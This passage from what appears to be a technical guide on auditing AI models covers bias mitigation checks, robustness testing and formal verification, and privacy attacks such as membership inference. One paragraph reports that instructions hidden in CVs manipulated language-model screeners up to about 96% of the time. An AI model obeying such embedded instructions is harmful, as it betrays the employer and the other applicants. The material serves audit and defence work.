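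The static part starts with data lineage, the record of where the data came from and who changed them. Galdon Clavell's checklist covers version control for the datasets, code and software libraries, and a policy for keeping a sample of training data for later audits. Without such records, the auditor cannot be sure that the "before" data are the original data, and a provider could make a weak mitigation look strong by substituting a more biased dataset for the original.

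The auditor then reruns the pipeline from the original data and checks that it produces the same records and weights. For reweighing, the auditor can recalculate every weight by hand from the four counts, but must also confirm that the training program used the weights. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a proposal for standard information sheets on mitigation methods, warns that reweighing is useful only if the model can incorporate the weights. If the program ignored them, the file of weights would still be correct, but the model would be the same as without reweighing.

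Developers generally check a mitigation by recalculating the bias measures afterwards, according to *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025). The gap may have narrowed, however, because the provider also added new records or features, or by chance. To isolate the effect, the auditor trains pairs of models that differ only in whether they use the mitigation. Both models in a pair start from the same data, settings and random seed. Five invented pairs might give these gaps in selection rates, in percentage points:

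| Seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap without reweighing | 12.1 | 10.8 | 11.5 | 13.0 | 11.6 | 11.8 |
| Gap with reweighing | 7.0 | 6.1 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Reduction | 5.1 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 5.8 | 5.3 | 5.0 |

The reductions have a standard deviation of 0.64. With five pairs, the 95% interval for the average reduction is 5.0 ± 2.78 × 0.64 ÷ √5, or 4.2 to 5.8 points. The mitigation worked, but the model would still fail a tolerance of 5 points.

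Using several random seeds matters most when there is little data. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* found that differences between seeds were small compared with differences between methods on every dataset but one. That dataset had only 400 test records, and on some measures results differed about as much between seeds as between methods.

Varying the random seed does not show how much the results depend on which people are in the data. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a finding by Friedler and colleagues that the results of mitigation methods depended on how the data were split into training and test sets. The auditor should therefore repeat the comparison with several splits and calculate an interval that accounts for which people were tested, as for any other gap.

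The mitigation must not change the test data, and it didn't in any of Kamiran and Calders's experiments. Reweighing makes the outcome rates equal across groups by construction, so a check on reweighed data would find no gap in the labels, whatever the model did. The provider has to set the test data aside before resampling, or copies of one record could end up in both the training and test sets. But unchanged test data still contain the old labels. If those labels are biased, a fairer model may look less accurate, and the auditor needs the review panel's labels to tell whether it is.

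### How balanced data can produce a biased model

A dataset can have balanced representation and outcome rates and still be biased. For example, it might contain 500 men and 500 women, with 200 of each hired, but the interviewers hired men with at least 5 years' experience and women with at least 8. The numbers were equal because the women who applied had more experience. If 40% of the next applicants in each group had at least 5 years' experience and 20% had at least 8, a model that learned both rules would select 40% of the men and 20% of the women. The label-error indicator could have revealed the problem, because a panel would have found well-qualified women among those rejected.

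Reweighing can also leave a gap when every label is accurate. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) simulated 3,000 datasets for each of several scenarios and trained models on each dataset with and without reweighing. In one scenario, an event such as an illness affected 13.5% of one group and 10% of the other. Reweighing only halved the gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions, from 4.1 to 2.1 percentage points.

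The reason is that the main model, logistic regression, works with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the event. The two groups' overall rates differed by 0.34 in log-odds, and reweighing removed about that much. But the log-odds of people who were alike in every other feature differed by 0.7 between the groups, so about half of that difference remained.

The improvement also came partly from worse results for one group. When the group with the higher rate was a minority, the share of its cases that the model missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. This increase accounted for roughly three-quarters of the improvement in that measure. Reweighing moves each group's rate towards the overall rate, which is closer to the majority's, so a minority's rate changes more. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so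 checking it alone would not have revealed the problem. With one type of model, a decision tree, reweighing turned a 0.3-point gap in missed cases into a 4.3-point gap in the opposite direction.

*Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) found the same pattern with eight mitigation methods on tabular data. The methods narrowed gaps by raising selection rates for the disadvantaged group and lowering them for the favoured one. An audit report should therefore give each group's selection and error rates before and after mitigation, as well as the gap.

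Whether a lower rate for the favoured group is a harm depends on how accurate the labels are. Ionescu and colleagues used accurate labels, so every extra missed case was a real error. They point out that if doctors fail to diagnose a minority's illnesses, the group's recorded rate of illness is too low, and reweighing may correct some of the bias. In the invented hiring data, reweighing raises the women's hiring rate to 40%, which matches the panel's figure, but lowers the men's to 40%, below the panel's figure of 52.5%.

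A gain on one fairness measure may not extend to another. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) found that reweighing brought the ratio of two groups' true positive rates from 1.33 to exactly 1 on American credit data, and from 0.73 to 0.91 on Taiwanese data. But these gains did not reliably equalise recourse, which is how much rejected applicants in each group would have to change to be accepted.

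Balancing the data works better when the main fault is that a group is missing from it. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) built a set of face images balanced across intersecting groups, and the largest gap in true positive rates between racial groups fell by more than half. If the labels are at fault, adding more records from the same interviewers would only repeat the problem.

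### Whether gains survive a change of population

Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, some with methods for reducing bias, and tested them on X-rays from other places. Several methods closed fairness gaps in Boston without much loss of performance. But in five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, there was only a weak positive correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere. The models that encoded the least information about a patient's group were often the fairest in new places, so the predictability indicator has some practical value.

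Evidence from American census data is mixed. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) trained models on data from California and tested them on 11 other states in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*. With two standard mitigation methods, the overall share of positive predictions drifted below its target in states with a higher proportion of white residents. Their own method stayed closest to the target in every state. This drift is separate from the gap between groups, but it would matter to an employer that expects a model to select 40% of applicants everywhere.

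In *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026), three established methods were barely fairer than an unmitigated model in any of eight states, so they had little improvement in fairness to lose. The paper's new method was the fairest in all eight states but predicted less well in three.

Refitting the mitigation to local data may be more reliable than transferring a finished model. *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) repeated the same procedure from scratch in California and Texas, which differ in incomes and group sizes. Almost the same share of the original disparity remained in both states, 34.4% in California and 35.7% in Texas, where the gap fell from $16,357 to $5,846.

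*Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, a review of medical studies, likewise concludes that success on a developer's own test data does not show that a mitigation will still work elsewhere. An auditor of the hiring model should repeat the paired comparison for each region or type of job where the employer will use it. If only one office has enough data, the auditor should state that the claim applies only to that office.

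### Using sensitive data under EU law

Most of these checks require knowing each person's group. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so comparing men with women needs only an ordinary legal basis, while comparing ethnic groups needs a specific one.

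Article 4a of the AI Act permits the use of special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias. The preamble to the European Union's Digital Omnibus calls bias detection and correction "a substantial public interest", which is one of the grounds for using such data. The article allows deployers, and providers of systems that are not high-risk, to check for bias but does not require them to.

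Besides the limits on access and retention described earlier, the provider must pseudonymise the data, restrict their reuse and document who sees them. Its records must explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough. An auditor can check all of this by reviewing documents.

Because the provider must delete the data once the bias is corrected, a later auditor cannot repeat the before-and-after comparison for ethnic groups. The provider can keep the code, the results for each seed and the counts behind the weights, provided the counts are large enough not to identify anyone. It should not keep the weights attached to individual records. In the reweighing example, anyone who sees that a hired applicant has a weight of 1.6 knows that she is a woman, and weights based on ethnicity would reveal ethnicity in the same way.

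It is therefore better to plan the audit before the provider corrects the bias. The auditor can write the test program, have the provider's authorised staff run it on the sensitive data, and receive only the totals.

### Training data too large to inspect

Most of the indicators above cannot be calculated for a language model that screens CVs if it learned from billions of web pages, because such data has no field for sex and no record of who was hired. Retraining the model with and without a mitigation would cost far more than an audit. Smaller experiments are an imperfect substitute, because researchers cannot yet predict which changes to the training data would produce a desired behaviour. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, describes current fairness interventions as "empirical trial-and-error".

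A random sample can still test some statements about the data. Suppose a provider says that it removed all job advertisements that ask for applicants of one sex, and the auditor finds none in 10,000 random documents. At 95% confidence, up to about 3 in 10,000 documents could be such advertisements, or 1.5 million in a collection of 5 billion. The sample supports a claim that they are rare, but not that the provider removed them all. The auditor also needs assurance that the sample came from the data the provider used, which is a task for cryptographic proof.

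The later stages of training are easier to check. A provider usually adapts a general model to hiring with a much smaller set of examples, which an auditor can examine in full. The auditor can repeat the adaptation from the same general model with and without the mitigation, over several seeds. This measures the mitigation's effect, but any bias from the web pages is present in both versions. The auditor has to look for that bias in the model's decisions, and the claim should then be about those decisions, not the training data.

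## Testing and proving robustness

A model can be robust to one kind of change and not to another, so a testable claim has to state the change, its size and the behaviour that must stay the same. For example, a hiring model may handle typing errors well but reverse its decision when an applicant rewrites a list as a paragraph.

The auditor also has to decide whether the change falls within the model's intended use. A draft standard on statistical tests of neural networks (ISO/IEC, 2025) gives the example of a speech recogniser built for the German spoken in Germany. Background noise is within its intended use, but Austrian German is not. Testing the recogniser on Austrian speakers can still be worthwhile, because it shows buyers what would happen if they used it in Austria. For the hiring model, a CV with typing errors is within the intended use, while a CV from a country where the employer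 doesn't recruit is outside it.

The draft is Part 3 of the ISO/IEC 24029 series, *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*. Part 1, a technical report by ISO/IEC (2021), divides the methods into statistical, formal and empirical ones. Part 2, a standard by ISO/IEC (2023), covers formal methods, which aim at mathematical proof. According to ISO/IEC's catalogue, voting on Part 3 has closed but it is still under development. No part of the series yet creates a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

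### Five measures

| Measure | Calculation | Example for the hiring model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under corruption | Correct decisions ÷ all decisions, after random damage of a stated kind and severity | Swap two neighbouring letters in 5% of words |
| Accuracy under distribution shift | Correct decisions ÷ all decisions, on cases from a different population or period | Test a model trained on applicants up to 2025 on those from 2027 |
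| Worst-group accuracy | Lowest accuracy among the groups named in the claim | Compare office, warehouse and sales applicants |
| Decision flip rate | Changed decisions ÷ pairs tested, where the two versions of an input should get the same decision | Reword each CV without changing its facts |
| Accuracy under attack | Decisions that stay correct when someone searches for a harmful change within a stated limit ÷ all decisions | Search for the wording that gets an unqualified applicant selected |

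The invented hiring model selects 720 qualified applicants and rejects 990 unqualified ones, so it decides correctly for 1,710 of 2,000, an accuracy of 85.5%. Suppose the auditor adds typing errors and the model then decides correctly for only 1,650 of the same applicants, or 82.5%, a drop of 3 percentage points. Under the ISO/IEC draft, the parties must set a threshold for the drop before the test, and the model counts as robust if the measured drop is smaller. The draft also requires testing each disturbance separately where possible, as well as meaningful combinations. A report should include the accuracy as well as the drop, since a model that is right only half the time may show a small drop because it has little accuracy to lose.

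Accuracy can fall even when the model treats each kind of applicant exactly as before. The invented model is right about 80% of qualified applicants and 90% of unqualified ones, and 45% of the audit set is qualified. If a recession raised the qualified share to 70%, the result would be:

accuracy = 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 90% = 83%

Worst-group accuracy, here 80%, is the lowest overall accuracy that any mix of these two groups can produce, provided that accuracy within each group stays the same. This minimum depends on which groups the auditor chooses. Dividing the applicants by sex instead gives 85% for men and 86% for women, which hides the weaker performance on qualified people.

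### A flip-rate test

A flip-rate test needs no labels, because it compares two decisions by the same model. Suppose an auditor rewords 2,000 CVs without changing their content, runs both versions through the model, and finds that 40 decisions change:

flip rate = 40 ÷ 2,000 = 2.0%

95% interval = 1.4% to 2.7%

The interval is calculated exactly from the binomial distribution, which suits small counts better than the bell curve. Under the earlier robustness claim, fewer than 1% of decisions could change in each language group. The whole interval is above 1%, so at least one group must exceed the limit, which proves a breach.

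The same result would pass with a tolerance of 3%. With a tolerance of 2.5%, the evidence would be insufficient, because the true failure rate could be as high as 2.7%. Under the ISO/IEC draft, the model would still pass at 2.5%, because the draft's rule compares the threshold with the measured failure rate, not with the upper limit of 2.7%.

The rate may also differ between groups, which the average doesn't show. If half the CVs came from people writing in a second language, the 40 changes might be 10 among first-language writers and 30 among second-language writers, or rates of 1% and 3%. To show with 95% confidence that a group's rate is below 1%, a provider that tested 1,000 of that group's CVs must have found at most 4 changes.

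The main difficulty in rewording a text is keeping its content unchanged. Researchers often have a language model do the rewording under strict instructions. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) told the model not to add or remove qualifications, to keep the same number of roles and to stay within about 10% of the original length. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) also told its model to preserve every job title, date and number and not to exaggerate seniority.

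A language model may not follow its instructions, so the auditor has to check the results. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) used a program that rejected any version with a missing fact or an unsupported new skill. It accepted 505 of the 510 CVs. Such a program can confirm that dates are intact but may miss a change from "helped to run" to "led", so someone should also read a sample.

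The auditor should also run some of the original CVs twice, because a language model can give different answers to identical text. If 15 of 2,000 unaltered CVs got a different decision the second time, the wording would not account for all 40 changes.

### Rewording and context in language models

Chen and Xiao created 102 fictitious candidates for 17 occupations and wrote five versions of each candidate's CV: the original, a wordier one, one in paragraphs instead of bullet points, one in the polished style of an AI writing tool, and one jumbled as if software had extracted it from a badly formatted file. Six small open language models scored every CV separately. The researchers then checked whether the new versions changed which candidate in each pair scored higher.

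Between 28.5% and 45.6% of these comparisons changed with the presentation. Llama-3.1-8B was the best at recognising the stronger candidate, doing so in 78.1% of pairs, yet 29.6% of its comparisons changed. For one of the weaker models, disordered layout caused the most changes and extra words the fewest.

These rates are far higher than the 2% in the invented test but not directly comparable with it, because they count changes in the order of two candidates, including ties that became preferences. One in five of the original pairs consisted of equally qualified candidates, whose order can easily change with a small change in score. A select-or-reject decision, as in the invented test, changes only if the score crosses the cut-off. The study used fictitious candidates and small models, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of its size in commercial products.

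A low flip rate is not a sign of good decisions either, since a model that rejected every candidate would have a flip rate of zero. Two simple keyword-matching programs in the same study had flip rates of only 4.0% and 5.2%, but picked the stronger candidate less than half the time. They were stable partly because the rewritten CVs kept many of the keywords.

A model's judgement of a CV can depend as much on the text around the CV as on the wording inside it. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four language models on 210 CVs for 14 jobs and asked for judgements in six forms, including pass or fail, a score, and a choice between two candidates. Scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail answers did. When the models chose between two candidates, the order in which the candidates appeared significantly affected the choice. An auditor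 can measure this effect by presenting each pair in both orders and counting how often the choice changes.

Roy and colleagues also tested CVs containing instructions meant to manipulate the model. These instructions succeeded up to about 96% of the time, but the rate fell below 6% when the system clearly separated the employer's rules from the applicant's text. The improvement came from the system around the model, so an audit of the model alone could have missed it. Some attacks left the decision unchanged but made the stated reasons inconsistent with the CV, which a flip rate would not detect.

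### Why accuracy under attack is an upper bound

The figure of 6% applies to the attacks that the researchers tried, and a more skilful attacker might do better. The same is true of every measurement of accuracy under attack. A model's true robust accuracy is the share of cases in which it decides correctly under every permitted change. An attack tries only some of those changes, so it can miss a harmful one and count the case as safe. A proof has the opposite weakness, since it may fail to cover a case that is in fact safe. For any set of cases:

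accuracy with proof ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Suppose an attack on the invented model leaves 1,400 of the 2,000 decisions correct, and 1,100 are proven to stay correct under any such attack. The true robust accuracy is then between 55% and 70%. A provider that reported only 70% would give the most favourable figure consistent with the evidence.

The ISO/IEC draft names two standard attacks for measuring adversarial robustness, the Fast Gradient Sign Method and Projected Gradient Descent. Both use the gradient, which shows how the model's error would change if each input number rose slightly. The first takes a single step in the direction that increases the error. The second takes many small steps, returning to the permitted range whenever a step goes outside it.

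A model can defeat gradient-based attacks without being robust. If a provider rounds the model's scores to whole numbers, a tiny change in the input usually doesn't change the score. The gradient is then zero and gives the attack no direction to follow, but the inputs that fool the model still exist. An attack that tries larger steps, or that works from a copy of the model without the rounding, may find them immediately.

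Many early defences passed tests that were too weak. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a "cat-and-mouse game" in which researchers proposed defences that seemed to work and others broke them with stronger attacks, and cites several such cases from 2017 and 2018.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems with deliberately hidden failures that Projected Gradient Descent has difficulty finding. An auditor can similarly plant a known weakness in a copy of the model and check that the attack finds it. The audit report should also state the permitted change to the input, the number of steps and restarts, and whether the attacker could see the model's weights.

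### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids the contest with attackers by changing the model into one whose robustness is easier to prove. The new, smoothed model adds random noise to an input many times, asks the original model about each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ (sigma). The procedure of Cohen and colleagues for one input has four steps:

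1. Run 100 noisy copies through the original model and note the most common answer.
2. Run 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often the model gives that answer.
3. From the count, calculate a lower confidence limit, p, for the probability of that answer.
4. If p is above 0.5, calculate the certified radius. Otherwise, give no guarantee.

radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function. It gives the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a bell curve has a share p of its area to the left. If 90,300 of the 100,000 copies get the same answer, the lower limit at 99.9% confidence is about 0.9. With σ = 0.5:

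radius = 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64

The radius is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the inputs. Suppose the provider has scaled the hiring model's inputs so that 1 unit is one standard deviation, which for experience is 5 years. The decision is then safe if the recorded experience changes by less than 3.2 years and nothing else changes. If two features change equally, each may change by only 0.45 units.

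The formula comes from a worst-case argument. When an input moves by a distance d, its cloud of noisy copies moves with it and still overlaps the old cloud. The probability of the top answer falls most if all the copies with a different answer lie on the side the input moves towards. Even then, it falls only to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ is the share of a bell curve to the left of a value. This stays above one half, so the answer remains the most common, as long as d is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Cohen and colleagues proved that these probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

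The argument assumes nothing about how the original model works, so the method can handle very large networks. In 2019 it gave the first strong guarantees on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The smoothed model classified 49% of the test photographs correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5, and 12% with a radius of at least 3. A radius of 1 covers a change of the full 255 brightness levels to one pixel, or of about 8 levels to each of 1,000 pixels. More noise allowed larger radii but reduced ordinary accuracy, from 67% with σ = 0.25 to 44% with σ = 1.

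Certifying a large radius takes many samples. With σ = 0.5, the radius would be about 1.2 if 1,000 noisy copies all got the same answer, and about 1.9 if 100,000 did.

The guarantee covers only the smoothed model, so the employer has no guarantee if the provider certifies that model but deploys the original to save computing time. The radius for each input also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so about 2 in every 2,000 radii could be wrong. An attacker may also be able to make the vote so close that the smoothed model declines to answer, which could delay a job application.

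Ordinary smoothing protects against changes of the same size in every direction, but an employer might want to allow for larger errors in recorded experience than in a test score. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later versions that allow larger changes in some directions than in others. None of these methods applies directly to the text of a CV, because bell-curve noise can be added to numbers but not to words.

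### Bound propagation and exact verification

Other methods prove the robustness of the original network. Bound propagation starts with the range of permitted inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the range of values each part of the network could take. If even the lowest possible final score is above the cut-off, no permitted change can alter the decision.

Take a tiny network with one input, x, which may be anything from −1 to 1. It calculates two intermediate values, a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and selects the applicant if the score 1.5 − a − b is above zero. Both a and b can range from 0 to 1, so the simplest calculation gives:

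lowest score = 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5

This calculation doesn't prove that the applicant stays selected, because it allows a and b to both be 1, which is impossible for the same x. Better methods bound each value by a linear function of x. Here a is at most (x + 1)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to 1 for every x, so the score is at least 0.5 and the applicant stays selected.

In larger networks the lines may be too loose as well. The program can then split the problem, for example into x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0. In the first case b is zero, in the second a is zero, and the score is at least 0.5 in both. Programmers call this branch and bound. It is an exact method, because with enough time it finds either a proof or a counterexample, a permitted input that changes the decision. But if 30 intermediate values each need splitting, the program could have to check about a billion cases. If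 it stops early, the result is inconclusive, which is the third outcome in ISO/IEC's standard on formal methods.

Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 intermediate values. By 2026, the problems in the competition that Ladner and colleagues describe included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, with input changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole picture. The leading programs all combined straight-line bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

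The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard a proof will be, since a proof about one pixel in a huge network may be easier than a proof about every pixel in a small one. The results below are for networks that researchers trained to make proofs easier. α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 images per network.

| Images | Largest change to each colour value, out of 255 | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with proof | Unresolved |
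|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | Standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are collections of small pictures in 10 and 200 categories, respectively. In the first row, an auditor could guarantee that the network classifies about two in three pictures correctly, even after changes too small for most people to notice. The wide network in the second row has lower proven accuracy, but it isn't necessarily less robust. If all the unresolved cases were safe, its figure would be nearly 75%, compared with less than 73% for the standard network.

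These methods are far from being able to verify language models. The transformers in the competition, which have the same basic design as language models, had only two or three layers and classified small pictures. In the text problems, a separate language model turned each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with 128 intermediate units classified the list. The researchers reworded each sentence many times, drew the smallest box that contained all the resulting lists, and asked for a proof that the small network would classify every point in the box the same way. Such a proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a rewording the researchers did not include may fall outside the box.

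A credit or hiring model that takes a few dozen numbers as input is a much better candidate for formal proof. One long-standing problem in the competition uses networks with five inputs and 300 units that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Proofs about networks of this size can cover whole ranges of inputs, not just inputs close to a single case. Some other problems in the competition require a proof that a larger input always gives a larger output. For a hiring model, the equivalent would be a proof that more experience never lowers any applicant's score.

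Even a finished proof can be wrong if the program that produced it has errors. Eight of the 13 programs in the competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked the required counterexample. The winner had one such answer, and a program still in early development had 955. An auditor can easily check a counterexample by running it through the model, but proofs are harder to check. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that another program can verify. Until then, an auditor can run two independent programs and include some problems with known answers.

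Many verification programs treat a model's arithmetic as exact, but the deployed model rounds its numbers, so a decision very close to the cut-off may differ from the proved one. The ISO/IEC draft requires providers to take account of changes in arithmetic when they move a network to new hardware. Zhang and Chu's experiments with 8-bit storage showed that such changes can reverse an audit verdict.

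### When random trials find no failures

If a proof is out of reach, the auditor can still estimate how rare failures are. Suppose 3,000 randomly chosen changes produce no failures. If the true failure rate were f, the probability of this result would be (1 − f) multiplied by itself 3,000 times. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − f)^3,000 = 0.05, so f ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

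Showing that the failure rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. One failure in 3,000 trials would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 0.16%.

The result holds only for changes drawn in the same way as those in the test. The ISO/IEC draft warns that statistical methods "are not sound", meaning they cannot guarantee the absence of failures. Even at a failure rate of 0.05%, someone who tried 10,000 random variants of a CV would expect about 5 to work. An attacker doesn't choose at random, and a directed search would probably need fewer attempts.

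The auditor must also state what varied between trials. Testing 3,000 versions of one CV gives a failure rate for that applicant, while testing one version each of 3,000 CVs gives an average over applicants. That average can be low even if the model always fails for a particular person. If 1 applicant in 2,000 used a file format that the model could never read, a test of 3,000 applicants would have about a 22% chance of including no one who used it.

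### Requirements for a robustness audit

With so many possible tests, auditors need some agreement on what a robustness audit should contain. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, narrowed 2,890 records from the research literature to 74 papers and derived 43 requirements from them. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement. About 81% of the ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree", and 41 of the 43 requirements met the study's standard for strong support, which required at least three-quarters of respondents to agree and a median rating of at least 4 out of 5. Comments from two respondents led to a 44th requirement, which nobody has rated.

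The table applies five of the requirements to the hiring model.

| Requirement | Application to the hiring model |
|---|---|
| Define the claim, the boundary of the system, the types of disturbance and any justified exclusions | Include rewording and typing errors; exclude handwritten CVs because the employer doesn't accept them |
| Specify the access that the assessment needs | Ask for the weights if the claim concerns attacks by someone who has them |
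| Add further test methods where one is not enough | Follow the flip-rate test with a search for harmful wordings |
| Reassess when the data, users, attacks, model or conditions of use change | Repeat the tests before version 4 replaces version 3 |
| Identify outside models, data and services, and state how limited access to them restricts the conclusion | Name the language model that the provider rents from another company |

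The high level of agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 8.3% of the 1,720 people invited replied, and the researchers had found many of them by searching for contributors to robustness projects, who were likely to favour thorough audits. The literature search covered only papers that mentioned both practitioners and interviews or surveys, so it may have missed technical work on attacks and proofs. Nobody has tried the requirements in a real audit to see whether they help find failures.

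Some of the requirements are also in tension. One is for standard measures, so that buyers can compare models, and another is for tests and thresholds tailored to each use. An auditor could satisfy both by reporting a standard typing-error test alongside tests designed for the employer's own applicants. The auditor must also record trade-offs between robustness and other properties, including accuracy, privacy and fairness.

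The two respondents' requirement matters most for language models. A hiring product often sends each CV to a model that another company runs and can update without notice. The auditor may have no access to that model's weights, and a flip rate measured in March may no longer hold after an update in April. The claim should therefore state the exact version of the outside model, and the provider should have to repeat the test whenever that version changes.

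## Measuring privacy leakage and checking differential privacy claims

Membership inference reveals only whether a record was in the training data. Attribute inference uses the model to fill in an unknown field, such as an applicant's disability, from the fields an attacker already knows. In the worst case, known as extraction, the model reproduces whole records word for word.

Some attacks reveal facts about groups instead of individuals. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, describe model inversion, which recovers the general features of a class of records, and property inference, which reveals properties of the whole dataset. They mention that a classifier trained on bitcoin logs revealed whether the machines that produced the logs had patches for two well-known processor flaws.

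Attribute inference is easy to confuse with ordinary prediction. If most applicants who ask for step-free access have a disability, anyone can guess that a new applicant who asks for it has one, even if the model has never seen that person's record. The auditor should therefore run the same attack on comparable people outside the training data and count only the difference in success rate as leakage.

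### A membership inference attack step by step

Auditors use membership inference more than any other privacy attack because it is simple and extraction attacks build on it. Models usually fit their training records better than new ones, so the most basic attack calculates the model's loss on a record, which is low when the model confidently gives the correct answer, and guesses that records with a low loss were in the training data.

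Some applications are easy to predict whether or not the model has seen them, however, and others remain hard even after training. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) explains that attacks without a correction for this cannot reliably separate easy non-members from hard members. Carlini and colleagues' likelihood ratio attack makes the correction by estimating how models treat one particular record with and without training on it. For Maria, an invented applicant, the steps are:

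1. Draw many random samples of similar applications, add Maria's to half of them, and train a "shadow model" on each sample.
2. Record each shadow model's score for Maria's application, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer.
3. Fit one bell curve to the scores from models trained with her application and another to the scores from models trained without it.
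4. Find the audited model's score for her application, and divide the height of the first curve at that score by the height of the second.
5. Guess that she is a member if this ratio is above a threshold, chosen so that the attack wrongly flags only a small share of known non-members.

Suppose the scores average 3 with Maria's application and 1 without it, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. If the audited model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95, its score is ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05) = 2.94. At that score, the first curve is about 6.6 times as high as the second, which is evidence that the provider trained on her application.

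Training hundreds of shadow models is impractical when the audited model is large. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) replaces them with "neighbours", records that resemble the target record but were not in the training data. The audited model's scores on the neighbours are used to estimate the score it would have given the target without training on it. However, if a neighbour is nearly identical to the target, memorisation of the target raises the neighbour's score too and hides the leak.

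### Why average accuracy is a poor measure

Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. The other has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first produces results an attacker could use.

A real attack had the same weakness. On a model trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, the basic loss attack was right 60% of the time when tested on equal numbers of members and non-members. At a threshold that flagged only 0.1% of non-members, it identified no members. The attack was good only at recognising non-members. It correctly classified all of the 1% of pictures with the highest loss, but only 48% of the 1% with the lowest loss.

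Auditors report an attack's true positive rate (TPR), the share of members it flags, at a very low false positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members it flags. With a TPR of 5% at an FPR of 0.1%, an attack on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members flags about 50 members and 1 non-member, so nearly everyone it flags was in the training data. Measuring such a low FPR takes many thousands of non-members, since 0.1% of 1,000 is one person.

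The strength of the attack matters as much as the measure. Rita and colleagues ran three attacks on CIFAR-10 models and measured the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%. RelaxLoss, in the second row, is a training method designed to reduce leakage, but it has no mathematical guarantee.

| Training method | Loss-based attack | Attack with neighbours | Attack with shadow models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 23.4% | 85.0% | 97.0% |
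| RelaxLoss | 1.1% | 21.5% | 69.2% |
| Differentially private training | 0.7% | 2.5% | 12.2% |

RelaxLoss would look almost as private as differentially private training if tested only with the loss-based attack, but the attack with shadow models identified 69% of the members. The researchers deliberately mislabelled the target pictures to make the models memorise them, so these rates apply to vulnerable records, not typical ones. The neighbour attack also used a saved early version of each model, which a provider can keep but an outsider rarely has.

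If the attack named in the hiring model's privacy claim were loss-based, a pass would therefore be weak evidence of privacy.

### When members and non-members differ in date or source

A membership test is sound only if members and non-members are alike in everything except membership. Suppose an auditor uses applications from 2025, which the provider trained on, as the members and applications from 2026 as the non-members. A program that read only the dates would separate the two groups perfectly without querying the model. A membership attack can also separate them by age, though less obviously, because the newer applications mention newer software and job titles. The auditor would then report a leak that may not exist.

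Drawing members from one website and non-members from another causes the same problem. The flaw can also hide a real leak if the non-members are easier to predict.

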